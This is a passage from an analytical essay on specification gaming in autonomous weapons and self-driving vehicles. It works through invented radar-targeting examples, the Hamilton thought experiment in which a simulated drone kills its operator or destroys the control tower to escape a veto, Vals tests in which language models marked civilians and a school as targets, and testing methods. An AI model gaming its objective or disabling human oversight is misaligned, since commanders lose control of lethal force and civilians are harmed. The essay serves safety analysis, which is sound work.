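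None of these accounts describes a fielded weapon that plans a whole attack by itself from a stated mission. The next three examples therefore concern a kind of weapon that militaries are moving towards and use invented numbers.

### Hits and military effect

Suppose the valley contains six radars. One large radar provides 60 percent of the enemy's coverage, a second large one provides 20 percent, and four small ones provide 5 percent each. The aircraft carries four weapons. It takes two weapons to destroy a large radar and one to destroy a small one.

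| Plan | Radars hit | Coverage removed |
|---|---|---|
| Four small radars | 4 | 20% |
| The larger of the two large radars and two small ones | 3 | 70% |
| Both large radars | 2 | 80% |

An optimiser that counts radars will choose the first plan, which leaves the transports exposed to four-fifths of the original radar coverage. Ranking the three plans by this count reverses the commander's order of preference.

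The count can also leave out a success. If the enemy's operators switch off every radar for the afternoon because they fear an attack, the transports can cross safely, but the aircraft scores nothing. And if hitting a wrecked radar again adds to the count, the aircraft gains by attacking wrecks, as the StarCraft agents gained by damaging shields that had recovered. The designers could instead score an estimate of how much radar coverage the aircraft removed. That would be a better proxy, but it would depend on intelligence about each radar, and the aircraft would then tend to fire at decoys that the enemy had made look important.

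Governments also use counts to report on wars. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House statement that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, including 1,500 air-defence targets. These counts measure how much the military attacked, not how much weaker Iran's air defences became. They also don't show that anyone chose easy targets to raise the total.

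### The incomplete list of protected sites

Suppose a clinic opened last month beside one of the four small radars, and nobody has added it to the list. The aircraft obeys the rule about listed sites and still strikes beside the clinic. The faulty objective makes this worse, because a system that counts radars will attack all four small ones, whereas strikes on the two large ones would have been far from the clinic.

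The harm limit may not help. If the software estimates casualties from the same out-of-date map, it will count no civilians near that radar and may rate the radar the safest target in the valley. A planner that prefers low estimates will then tend to choose places where the map omits people. As with the depot vehicle's mislabelled farm tracks, this is gaming if the planner would have sent the aircraft elsewhere with a correct map. If the aircraft had only one possible target, the same strike would simply result from a mistake in the list.

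Outdated site data can cause great harm even without specification gaming. On 28 February 2026 a missile attack killed more than 150 people, most of them children, at a primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The site had been part of a military base, but by 2016 it had been walled off and turned into a school, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*. Völkerrechtsblog's *lessons learned from the minab school strike* relays reports that US commanders took the coordinates from old intelligence that still labelled the school a military objective, and apparently did not check it against newer imagery. Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI, for the error. The published accounts don't suggest that software picked the school because it scored well, so this was not specification gaming. But an autonomous weapon using the same data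 would have had the same wrong label, perhaps with nobody to question it.

### Permission to fire when threatened

The last rule in the specification lets the aircraft fire only at a radar that is tracking it. The aircraft could satisfy this rule by staying hidden from every radar and never firing. But if it scores points for hits, it gains by getting a radar to track it, because it may then fire.

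Suppose the aircraft can fly far from the radars, with a 10 percent chance that one will track it, or close to them, with an 80 percent chance. Half of its permitted attacks succeed. The distant route brings an expected 0.05 hits and the close one 0.40. The designers may have given the system a reason to keep away by charging it for the loss of the aircraft. If the close route adds a 20 percent chance of loss, the charge has to exceed

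$$\frac{0.40 - 0.05}{0.20} = 1.75$$

hits before the distant route scores better. With any lower charge, the aircraft will fly at the radars until one of them tracks it, and then fire with full permission.

Whether provoking a threat in order to fire counts as gaming depends on what the commander wanted. In the Vietnam War, American crews known as Wild Weasels drew air-defence radars into tracking them so that they could attack the radars, and a commander today might want the same. But when aircraft patrol a tense border, commanders allow them to fire only under threat to avoid starting a fight. Provoking a threat would then defeat the rule's purpose, and the log would show only that the aircraft fired after coming under threat.

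### Distinction and proportionality

The protected-site list and the harm limit stand in for the law of armed conflict. *Distinction* requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (Opinio Juris, 2026) treats it as unresolved how militaries uphold these principles when they rely on algorithms to choose targets.

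Distinction is hard to measure because a person's or object's legal status often isn't visible. It can depend on what someone is doing, and it can change in seconds when a soldier surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. A camera can record a raised arm or a rifle, but these are only proxies for legal status. Nobody may ever establish who was killed in a strike, so a military may not know its error rate in combat.

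A classifier's error rate alone does not show what share of the vehicles it marks as targets will be civilian, because that also depends on the mix of vehicles in the area. Suppose an area has 10 military lorries and 1,000 civilian ones, and a classifier labels 99 percent of each kind correctly. It will mark about 10 military lorries and about 10 civilian ones as targets, so half of the lorries it marks will be civilian. If the area had equal numbers of each, only 1 in 100 would be. Albergotti asks where to draw the line between a weapon with a 90 percent chance of hitting the intended target and one with a 99.9999 percent chance. That question is worth settling, but the chance of hitting the intended target does not account for the chance that the weapon has chosen the wrong target.

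Proportionality adds a comparison between expected civilian harm and expected military advantage, which have no common unit. Both are forecasts, and the advantage depends on the wider operation, which a weapon may have no information about. A programmer could replace the comparison with a cap of, say, five expected civilian deaths per strike. The cap would allow a strike expected to kill four civilians to destroy one parked lorry, which most lawyers would surely call excessive. It would also forbid a strike expected to kill six to stop a bombardment that was about to kill hundreds, which may well be lawful. An optimiser would apply no penalty to expected harm below the cap, although the law requires attackers to avoid civilian harm where they feasibly can.

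The programmer could instead set a penalty that subtracts a certain amount of military advantage for each expected death. That turns the legal limit into a soft constraint, so any number of deaths can be justified if the advantage is large enough or is overestimated by enough. A cap or a penalty may still be useful as an extra safeguard, provided nobody treats passing that check as proof that an attack is lawful.

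### Colonel Hamilton's drone

The events in the best-known story about a weapon gaming its objective never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's published summary quoted him describing a simulation in which a drone learned to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying the sites, but a human operator made the final decision on each attack and sometimes told it not to attack.

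Hamilton said of the drone, "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective." He added that after the trainers took away points for killing the operator, the drone began destroying the communication tower the operator used to stop it.

News outlets around the world picked up the story at the start of June, and some readers thought a real person had died, though Hamilton had described a simulated death even in his first account. An Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, told Insider that the service "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations" and that Hamilton's remarks seemed to have been taken out of context and meant as an anecdote. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military, based on plausible scenarios. He said "we've never run that experiment, nor would we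 need to" in order to see that the outcome was plausible.

The story is therefore not evidence of how any system behaves, and it does not belong in a list of recorded cases. It can still illustrate how a veto interacts with a score if the missing details are filled in. Suppose there are ten missile sites, each worth 1 point, and the operator forbids attacks on four of them.

| What the drone does | Score if silence counts as permission | Score if every attack needs approval |
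|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 6 | 6 |
| Kills the operator first, with no penalty | 10 | 0 |
| Kills the operator first, with a 5-point penalty | 5 | −5 |
| Destroys the tower first | 10 | 0 |

In the first column, the penalty makes killing the operator a bad choice, but the drone can still gain the same 10 points by attacking the tower. In the second column, neither attack gains anything, because the drone has no permission to fire when nobody can reach it. The result therefore depends on whether the software lets the drone fire when it receives no instructions, which Hamilton's account doesn't specify. The simulation would also have needed an operator and a tower that the drone could attack, and enough training for the drone to discover that attacking them raised its score. Hamilton was right that a flawed specification could produce this outcome, but a designer would also have had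 to make several other choices.

### Head-on attacks in the AlphaDogfight Trials

A documented simulation from 2020 comes closer to gaming. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether software could win close-range air combat. In the August final, an agent trained by the company Heron Systems using reinforcement learning fought an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, with guns only, and won all five fights.

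The agent often won by flying straight at its opponent and firing accurately in the moments before they passed. US pilots are not allowed to make head-on gun attacks in training because of the risk of collision. The contest had no such rule, and collisions in the simulator put no one in danger. The simulator also gave the agent exact information about the other aircraft's position, which no pilot has in a real fight.

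If DARPA wanted to find out which agent could win under the simulator's rules, the head-on attacks were a success, like AlphaGo's move 37. But if it wanted tactics that an air force could use, the agent had exploited missing limits and unrealistic sensing. DARPA presented the trials as a first step towards pilots trusting such software, so it had both aims, and the case is best treated as borderline. The trials involved no weapon. In 2023 DARPA and the Air Force flew AI agents in a modified F-16 against a crewed one, with safety pilots on board, and reported that the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off.

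### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March it hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April it shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's electronic identification, which should have marked it as friendly, was not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence. In the second case, the system mistook the aircraft for a ballistic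 missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators were trained to trust the software.

The Tornado matched the criteria in the Patriot's software, so part of the specification was at fault. But the Patriot applied a fixed, incorrect rule to what it sensed, rather than searching for ways to score more hits and discovering that friendly aircraft would count. Narrower criteria or a working identification signal might have saved the crew, but a better objective would have changed nothing. These were cases of misperception that the operators did not catch.

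### Body counts in Vietnam

People have gamed military measures without software. The Vietnam War had few front lines to show who was winning, so US commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead. This seemed reasonable in a war of attrition, because an army that loses soldiers faster than it can replace them eventually has to stop fighting.

Officers knew that their superiors judged them partly by body counts. For *The War Managers* (1977), Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed the Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam, and 61 percent of those who replied said that the body count was often inflated. The US 9th Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 enemy fighters in Operation Speedy Express, which ran from December 1968 to May 1969, but captured only 748 weapons, a ratio of more than 14 reported deaths to each weapon. The Army's inspector general later estimated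 that between 5,000 and 7,000 of the dead may have been civilians.

Some units corrupted the measurement by inventing or exaggerating deaths. Others could raise the number by killing people who were not fighters, since nobody could easily check who the dead had been. The second problem matters more for autonomous weapons because it requires no dishonesty. A system that scored a point for each person it classified as an enemy would also score a point for every civilian it misclassified, and would record each one as a success. The officers in Vietnam, unlike such a system, understood the purpose of the measure, but this did not prevent the abuse.

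### The Vals tests of November 2026

The most recent evidence concerns language models. In *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), the evaluation company Vals AI tested whether general-purpose models would perform one narrow job inside a weapons system. It tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). In the first setting, the models marked targets in drone footage, most of it computer-generated and modelled on the war in Ukraine. In the second, they reported whether people were visible below a drone, and each positive report led to a simulated strike. In the third, they marked and ranked targets in real satellite images of Minab, including the area around the school.

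Vals found that the models usually complied and no automatic filter blocked a request. The models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated in the drone images. Most models in the survey continued after seeing casualties. GPT-6 Astra covered all 30 locations, although it received pictures of the aftermath after 20 of its reports.

NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports how often individual models marked targets when the researchers asked plainly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 73 percent of its responses to the drone images, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did so in 79 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the Minab school as a military target in 69 percent of responses, twice the rate of any model from another company. OpenAI's three models never marked it. Anthropic called the results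 "not acceptable" and said it was adding safeguards.

These are serious findings about willingness and mistakes, but they do not show specification gaming. A model that marks a school when asked for military targets has failed the stated task, and nothing in the results suggests that it was pursuing a score. In the survey, a model that reported people below the drone was following its instructions exactly. The percentages for drone images are not error rates, because they include every response that marks a target, even if the target is a real tank. Vals did not evaluate the models' accuracy, their compliance with the law of armed conflict or their performance in a deployed system.

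### No confirmed case in a fielded weapon

There is no confirmed public case of a fielded weapon gaming its specification. Hamilton's drone was imaginary, and Heron's agent fought only in a simulator. The Patriot was a fielded weapon, but its failure was misclassifying aircraft. The body counts were inflated by people, and Vals tested models that were not part of a weapon.

This absence of known cases is only weak evidence that the fault is rare in weapons. Most fielded systems match signatures and have little chance to game anything, so we can learn little from their record about weapons that plan. A military that found a case would also have reasons to keep it secret. Gaming might also be hard to recognise, since an aircraft that had hit four unimportant radars would report a successful mission. The stronger reason to expect gaming is indirect, and comes from the many recorded cases in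 other systems that search for high scores, including systems whose designers were careful.

### Limits in US policy

The main US policy on these weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires that the weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input. Developers must test it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Exceptions include human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks.

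An aircraft that left the valley or operated for more than two hours would break these rules. The aircraft that hit the four small radars would have stayed within both limits. A reviewer who asked what the commander intended could find the fault, but only by comparing the number of radars hit with the effect on the transports' route.

In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a review of 10 of more than 300 military AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four projects said their requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. Some of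 the projects were at an early stage. The principles come from a memo and are not binding, and the office that teaches them had filled only three of its ten posts.

### The ICRC's proposals and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and restrict the rest. Since 2021 it has proposed limiting the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use, keeping the weapons away from civilians, and ensuring that a person can supervise them and switch them off. Most of these restrictions would limit the damage a weapon can do if its objective is wrong, but would not correct the objective. The ban on unpredictable weapons goes further because it could rule out weapons that plan for themselves, which are attractive partly because they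 may find plans their operators did not foresee.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked for a binding instrument by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting the negotiations at the convention's review conference in Geneva the following month.

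The conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to a binding mandate. It gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. The group may still propose a binding protocol. ABC Color reports that Russia, the United States and Israel did most to block a binding mandate. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names all three as opponents of binding measures.

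Accounts of the result differ on whether the states agreed to negotiate. ABC Color describes an agreement to open formal negotiations, while the ICRC regretted that the conference had failed to agree a clear mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. The Los Angeles Times quotes the states' own wording, which was to "elaborate" on a possible accord. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Until the group reports, the convention has no rule specific to autonomous weapons, and the existing law of armed conflict applies to them as to any other weapon.

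## Why the same fault does more harm in weapons and vehicles

The CoastRunners boat caught fire again and again, and all it cost OpenAI was some computing time. A delivery vehicle with an equally faulty objective could kill someone, even if its planner were no more likely to exploit the fault. The likelihood of gaming and the harm it does are separate quantities, and a rough formula keeps them apart:

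$$\text{expected harm} = r \times T \times h.$$

Here r is the number of times a day that gaming occurs across all the systems in use, T is the number of days before someone stops it, and h is the average harm each time. The boat gamed its score in every race, so r was high, but h was close to zero. Developers of vehicles and weapons usually test more and give their machines less freedom, so each machine may game its objective far less often, but the total harm can still be much greater.

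### Harm without a reset

Engineers often correct an objective by trial and error, as the driving researchers in Knox and colleagues' survey did. In a simulator, they can restart from the same point after a crash. On a road, a crash that reveals the same fault could kill someone, and correcting the objective protects only the people the vehicle meets afterwards.

*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), applies this worry to weapons. It borrows an example from machine-learning research, in which a cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Developers can let a system experiment in simulation instead, but it may then learn to exploit errors in the simulator, as the hide-and-seek agents did.

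### Action faster than intervention

A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 56 metres in the 2 seconds that a supervising driver might need to notice a problem and react. Paul Scharre, who helped create the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that letting an inattentive person grab the wheel at motorway speed in dense traffic is "merely the illusion of control". The wheel is a real safeguard when the car is slow and the supervisor is attentive.

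The supervisor also has to work out what is wrong. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve stuck open and its indicator light failed. Scharre reports that the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover the problem. Gaming can be harder to spot than a breakdown because even instruments that work perfectly will show good results if they display the measure the system is exploiting.

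UNIDIR adds that automation can make a supervisor's job harder, because people lose track of tasks they aren't doing themselves and tend to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it.

### One policy in every vehicle

Suppose a planner games its objective only in one unusual situation, which a vehicle meets about once in a million kilometres. A single vehicle driving 200 kilometres a day would meet it about once in 14 years. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles covers 2 million kilometres a day, so it would meet the situation about twice a day. If one encounter in 100 injures someone, the fleet would injure about seven people a year. A team that test-drove a million kilometres before launch would have a 37 percent chance of never meeting the situation.

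Ten thousand human drivers would meet the situation just as often, but Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of people would make the same mistake. Copies of one program may well do so, and they are especially likely to share gaming because it comes from a specification that every copy has, rather than from a part that wears out in one vehicle.

A shared fault can make many systems fail at once, even if it doesn't raise the average harm. Suppose each of 100 uncrewed aircraft has a 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong targets on any day. If they fail independently, an average of one does so each day, and the chance of ten or more doing so on the same day is less than one in a million. If they share a fault that the day's conditions trigger in all of them or in none, the average is still one a day, but all 100 attack the wrong targets on about one day in 100. An army could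 lose a war because of such a day, even if it could survive the same number of failures spread over time.

Running the same software in every vehicle also has an advantage, because a single update can correct them all if it works, whereas nobody can retrain 10,000 drivers overnight. In Waymo's school-bus case, regulators were still examining whether the update had worked.

### Opponents who look for gaps

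The situation in the fleet example is rare because nobody is trying to cause it, but in war an enemy who discovers such a situation can create it on every mission. Scharre calls this behavioural hacking, using a system's predictable behaviour to trick it. It requires no access to the software. For example, an enemy who learns that an aircraft scores points for radars can set out cheap transmitters to use up its missiles. The enemy is manipulating the system from outside, but the trick works because the objective counts something the commander does not value.

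The safety record of nuclear plants and airliners is a poor guide to how a weapon will perform against an opponent, because everyone who runs a plant or an airliner wants it to work safely. UNIDIR also points out that operators need to predict what their weapon will do, but a commander may not want it to be too predictable, because the enemy could then counter it.

Road vehicles have a milder version of this problem. A driver who learns that a robotaxi always gives way may cut in front of it, but few people have much to gain by making it crash.

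### Feedback that comes late

If the company with 10,000 vehicles notices its fault after three days, its vehicles will have encountered the situation about six times. After three months, they will have encountered it about 180 times. Companies usually have several ways to find out, including cameras, passenger complaints and police reports.

Scharre compares a system that nobody can supervise to a household thermostat whose owner is away and learns how it behaved only after coming home. A weapon may be out of contact because it is underwater or the enemy is jamming its radio. UNIDIR notes that a commander might also order radio silence to preserve surprise, and operators then couldn't shut down a weapon that had begun to act unsafely. Even a full report may not reveal the problem, as with the four small radars, so the commander might send the weapon out again the next day.

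### What a weapon can do before someone regains control

Scharre combines several of these factors in what he calls *damage potential*, the harm a system could do after it stops acting as its operator intended and before a person can correct it. For a weapon, this depends on its explosive power, rate of fire, ammunition and range, and on how long a person takes to correct it. The definition covers gaming as well as breakdowns, since in both cases the system isn't doing what its operator intended. Most of his examples, however, are malfunctions or unexpected interactions.

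He illustrates the idea with four weapons that attack radars: the HARM missile and the Harpy, which exist, and two hypothetical drones. All four could use the same sensor and targeting software, so he supposes that the same fault makes each of them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | Freedom to search | Wrong targets it could hit before someone intervenes |
|---|---|---|
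| HARM, a missile fired at a known or likely radar | About four and a half minutes of flight | One, near the intended target |
| Harpy, which circles until it finds a radar | More than two and a half hours over a wide area | One for each Harpy already in the air |
| Drone that needs approval for each strike | A wide area, but no attack without approval | One for each mistaken approval |
| Drone that needs no approval | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours and thousands of miles | As many as its missiles allow |

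A longer search also gives a weapon more chances to misidentify something, so more freedom to act can make a mistake both more likely and more harmful.

In 1999, the crew of an American F-15E over Serbia were steering a weapon by camera towards the supposed position of a radar, according to an account Scharre takes from another writer. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed a church and no identifiable radar. A weapon scored on reaching its coordinates would not have been rewarded for turning away. But human approval helps only if the person exercises judgement. In 2003, the Patriot crew approved an attack on a friendly Tornado.

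### Runaway guns and flash crashes

Common Dreams (2021) describes Scharre's comparison with a runaway gun, a defective machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger. The gunner can break the ammunition link or try to point the gun in a safe direction. The article claims that autonomous weapons "by definition" have no such safeguard, which is an overstatement, because sailors can physically disable the automatic guns on their own ship. The article also notes that a weapon can have the same effect without being defective. A weapon that games its objective will keep firing for as long as firing raises its score, even if every part works.

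Scharre also draws a comparison with the stock market. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 percent of its value in minutes. The US regulator's first report blamed an automated program, which completed in 20 minutes a sale that would normally take several hours, and the fast trading algorithms that reacted to it. Scharre notes that the program could have taken price and time into account, but its users had not set it to do so. Price and time were omitted attributes in the sense of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. Other investigators dispute the regulator's account. US prosecutors charged a London trader with market manipulation in 2015, and independent research points to several causes acting together.

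In Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, Scharre warns that autonomous weapons could set off a "flash war" in a similar way. Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast, and they tripped more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. In a piece published by CNAS (2018), the think tank where he works, Scharre argues that battlefields have no such safeguard. The comparison shows how a war could escalate, but not how likely this is. There has been no flash war, and opposing autonomous weapons have rarely, if ever, met, whereas trading algorithms interact all day.

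### What a clean test record can establish

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A clean record lets testers rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any value of p that would have made such a record less than 5 percent likely. The highest value they cannot rule out satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

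because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the *rule of three*. A hundred trials without a failure still leave room for a failure rate of about 3 percent.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the exact form of this calculation. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless vehicles are no deadlier, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same hundred vehicles.

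The fleet of 10,000 vehicles would cover 275 million miles in a little over seven months. But it would already be driving among the public, so people would take the risk before the evidence was available. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would be enough evidence that the vehicles match the human rate.

These figures also hold only if the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same. A software update may change the policy, and a move to a snowy city changes the conditions. Miles driven before either change are weaker evidence of how the vehicle will behave afterward. If the training method has changed, they may be very weak evidence about gaming, as the NetHack case showed.

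Weapons that choose their own targets are harder to test in realistic conditions than self-driving cars, which can be tested on public roads with a safety driver on board. UNIDIR notes that Google's cars had driven more than 2 million kilometres this way by 2016, and finds it hard to envisage an equivalent for these weapons. Realistic conditions would include civilians close to real targets and an enemy trying hard to deceive the weapon. An exercise can imitate these conditions, but the mock enemy will use only the tricks its organisers think of.

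Combat does not supply many trials either. According to Scharre, the Patriot system had only 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq, two of them against friendly aircraft. Even if all 11 had been correct, the upper bound on its error rate would have been about 24 percent. He also warns that a low error rate can still lead to many shootdowns. Testers would need about 30,000 trials without an error to demonstrate that the chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft is as low as 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a million encounters with friendly aircraft would lead to about 100 shootdowns, and the Defense Science Board put the Patriot's possible encounters in the millions.

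### Human drivers and soldiers

The harm that a faulty objective can do in weapons and vehicles doesn't show that people would do better. Kalra and Paddock report 32,719 deaths on US roads in 2013 and cite the road-safety regulator's finding that human error causes more than 90 percent of crashes. Alcohol is a factor in 41 percent of fatal crashes. Autonomous vehicles don't drive drunk, so they could save many lives even with a somewhat faulty objective. People also game the measures they are judged by, as American officers did with body counts in Vietnam.

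Comparing the crash records of people and machines is hard. Kalra and Paddock describe an early attempt using Google's test fleet, which drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 and was involved in 11 crashes, two with injuries and none fatal. The comparison suggested that the fleet had fewer crashes that only damaged property than human drivers did, but it covered too few miles for any conclusion about injuries or deaths. Only four of the 11 crashes were serious enough to require an official report. Four in 1.3 million miles is compatible with a true rate from about 84 to 788 per 100 million miles, while people have 190 reported crashes over that distance. Those figures are a decade old and are a poor guide to today's fleets. A newer comparison would need many more miles, and data from human drivers on the same kinds of road.

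Defense One describes a hypothetical in which self-driving cars cut road deaths by 90 percent, but a human driver could easily have prevented the deaths that remain. At the 2013 figures, about 29,400 fewer people would die each year, and about 3,300 would die in crashes that look inexcusable. The reduction would be a very strong reason to allow the cars, but not to leave a known fault in their objective, because correcting the fault would save more lives and give up none of the benefit.

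The roboticist Ronald Arkin made a similar argument for weapons in a 2009 book, summarised in *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024). Soldiers often break the laws of war, and an army survey of US troops returning from Iraq found that many would tolerate abuse or torture. A machine would feel no anger, fear or frustration, and its makers could give it better sensors and more cautious rules about harming civilians. Arkin requires machines to behave better than soldiers, not perfectly. *Army of None* (Carnegie Council, 2018), a talk by Scharre, supports the argument on one point, which is that the laws of war restrict what an attack may do but do not require a human to choose the target.

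Arkin's argument is strongest for crimes that soldiers commit out of rage or panic. It is much weaker for gaming, in which the machine follows its rules and the rules are wrong. Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy, points out that soldiers who break the law nearly always understand what it requires. He argues that this understanding would be difficult for a machine because the law mixes specific instructions with abstract principles. A machine could therefore break fewer of the rules that programmers can write down and still do badly on rules that can't be written as code.

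### Fixed instructions and narrow limits

Dangerous machines can also fail when they are given only step-by-step instructions. According to Scharre, eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The failure came from a situation that testing had not covered, not from an optimiser. Fixed instructions therefore suit simple tasks much better than driving on city streets.

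A narrow *operating domain* (the places, times and conditions in which a system is approved to act) limits the damage from either kind of design. Lowering a vehicle's top speed from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour cuts its energy in a full-speed collision by 64 percent. HARM is less dangerous than a fully autonomous drone largely because it can fly for only a few minutes. But a system can still game its objective inside its limits, as the aircraft in the valley did. Operators also have reasons to widen the limits, such as letting taxis serve more streets or giving weapons more range.

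Scharre and UNIDIR both rely on "normal accident" theory, which holds that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. The theory doesn't specify how often accidents happen, and good organisations can make them much rarer. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme, and by 2003 it had never lost a submarine certified under that programme. Scharre doubts that many different countries and armed services could apply the same discipline to all autonomous weapons.

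### Who is answerable

A system may game its specification without anyone having disobeyed an order or broken a rule. Defense One holds the person who launches an autonomous weapon responsible for putting it into operation, and the engineers and programmers responsible for how it selects targets. Blame could then fall on an engineer who has never seen the battlefield. Scharre maintains that whoever uses the weapon must still ensure that the attack is lawful.

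UNIDIR fears that designers and operators could become "designated scapegoats" for machines they cannot reasonably understand or control. It also argues that complexity alone does not remove human responsibility, because people decide how transparent to make a system and governments decide whether to permit it.

A fair division of blame would depend on what each person knew and could change. If staff officers made the number of radars the objective, they should answer for that choice. If the developers knew that the aircraft might provoke radars in order to fire at them, and didn't warn anyone, much of the blame is theirs. If they did warn the commander, who sent the aircraft to a tense border anyway, that blame shifts to the commander. A robotaxi's passenger chooses only the destination, so the company is responsible for the driving. There will also be faults that nobody could reasonably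 have foreseen. It would be unjust to punish an individual for these, but the organisation that chose to use the system could still compensate the victims.

UNIDIR suggests that, under a ban that allows exceptions, anyone who wants to introduce an autonomous weapon should have to show that it is safe. If they had to prove by trials alone that failures are very rare, exceptions would be almost impossible to obtain because of the number of trials required under the rule of three.

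## Methods for finding and closing the gaps

A rare fault can go undetected through millions of kilometres of ordinary driving. Engineers who suspect one can instead create the conditions that would trigger it. They can also design the system so that a flawed objective does less damage.

### Searching a simulator for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing uses a learning program to find another system's failures. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. The tester supplies a simulator, the system to be tested and a definition of failure, such as two aircraft coming dangerously close. The learning program works without access to the system's internal workings. It controls what the system does not, such as a pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors in a driving test.

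The testing program gains reward for causing a failure and loses reward for each unlikely disturbance it uses. If the penalty for each disturbance is the negative logarithm of its probability, adding the penalties is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing run with the smallest total penalty is also the most likely one. Suppose a simulated car will hit a pedestrian after one sensor error with a chance of 1 in 1,000, or after three separate errors that each have a chance of 1 in 20. The three together have a chance of 1 in 8,000, so the search should choose the single error.

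Lee also describes a version that searches for cases where one system fails and another does not. An operator could use it to compare a fleet's software before and after an update.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found more likely failures than an older search method, and found them more efficiently. The reinforcement learning solver had to start over for every initial position of the car and pedestrian. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, removed this restriction and found failures in problems that had been too large to search.

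The testing program can game its own objective. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that its search tends to find crashes that no driver could have avoided and to repeat the same kinds of failure. Engineers learn little from a collision caused by a pedestrian leaping in front of a car. Corso and colleagues built knowledge about driving into the search, which then found a wider range of useful failures.

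The search also finds only what testers have defined as failure. If they define it as a collision, the search will miss a car that parks on a slip road to raise the average speed. Human opponents are another problem because they have a reason to save their tricks until testing is over, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out.

### Measures kept out of the optimiser's reach

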